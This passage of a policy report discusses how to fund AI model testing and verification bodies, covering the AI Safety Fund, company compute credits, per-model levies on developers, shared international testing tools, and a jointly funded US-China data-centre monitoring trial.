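The best-known fund in this area is the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum announced in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. It supports independent research, including evaluations and red teaming. Pooling the money makes researchers less dependent on any one company, but most of the companies behind the fund develop the models that need testing. The starting sum would cover only about half of a medium-sized body's costs for one year, while the 0.01% levy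 would raise more than seven times as much every year.

A donor can get governments to share the cost by making its gift conditional on their contributions. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit backed by the investor Warren Buffett, offered the IAEA $50 million for a reserve of reactor fuel if governments contributed another $100 million. They did, and the first fuel arrived in Kazakhstan in 2019. The 13-year wait suggests that this method suits lasting facilities better than urgent tests.

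Free credits cover only a small part of a testing body's costs. In the illustrative budgets, running the models under test accounts for 17% of the medium body's costs and 11% of the leading body's. Most of the rest goes on staff, such as virologists, whom credits can't pay. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits, which will be worth most if the government also pays for enough scientists to use them.

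Credits also give the company leverage over the tester, since it can let them expire after a critical report. A law could remove this leverage by requiring developers to give approved testers free access for as long as a test takes. The company would bear the same cost, but the tester would no longer depend on its goodwill.

### Matching the money to the work

National testing needs permanent staff, so most of the money should come from the national budget, with a levy on developers for costs that grow with the number of models. In the medium body's $20.8 million budget, staff and security cost $12.5 million, and the other $8.3 million covers ten models. A government could pay for staff and security and charge developers $830,000 per model, which is less than a fifth of the fee for a new drug application. If the industry slowed down, the body would lose some of the levy but could keep its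 experts. The levy should go into a common fund, like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose for private verifiers.

Shared tools are the clearest public good, and the states that use them should share the cost by an agreed formula. The Network has no founding treaty that lets it demand contributions, but its members could sign a simpler agreement to pay fixed shares for, say, five years. They could begin with the $300,000 proficiency test and add a common stock of private tests once they trust each other with the questions. A foundation could pay for the first version if members promise to maintain it. Developers should not choose the tasks, although they could help find faults in retired tests.

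Poorer countries will need outside money for longer. A UN fund is the obvious channel, but it has no known pledges, so waiting for it would be unwise. The Network's richer members could start by paying the salaries, computing and running costs of one or two institutes for at least five years. Each local institute should decide what to test. Company credits are fine for training staff or trying out a new benchmark, as long as the institute has enough cash to repeat its most important tests when the credits end.

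It is too early in verification research to ask all states to contribute. The demonstration device for monitoring a data centre's network traffic might take ten engineers six months and cost about $1.25 million in salaries, excluding equipment. A foundation could pay for that now. Larger trials need money from both the US and China, because neither would trust equipment that the other had paid for and controlled. If they split the cost equally, either could stop the work by withholding its half. They could reduce that risk by paying in advance. For a three-year trial costing $20 million a year, each government would deposit $30 million with a neutral bank before inspections began.
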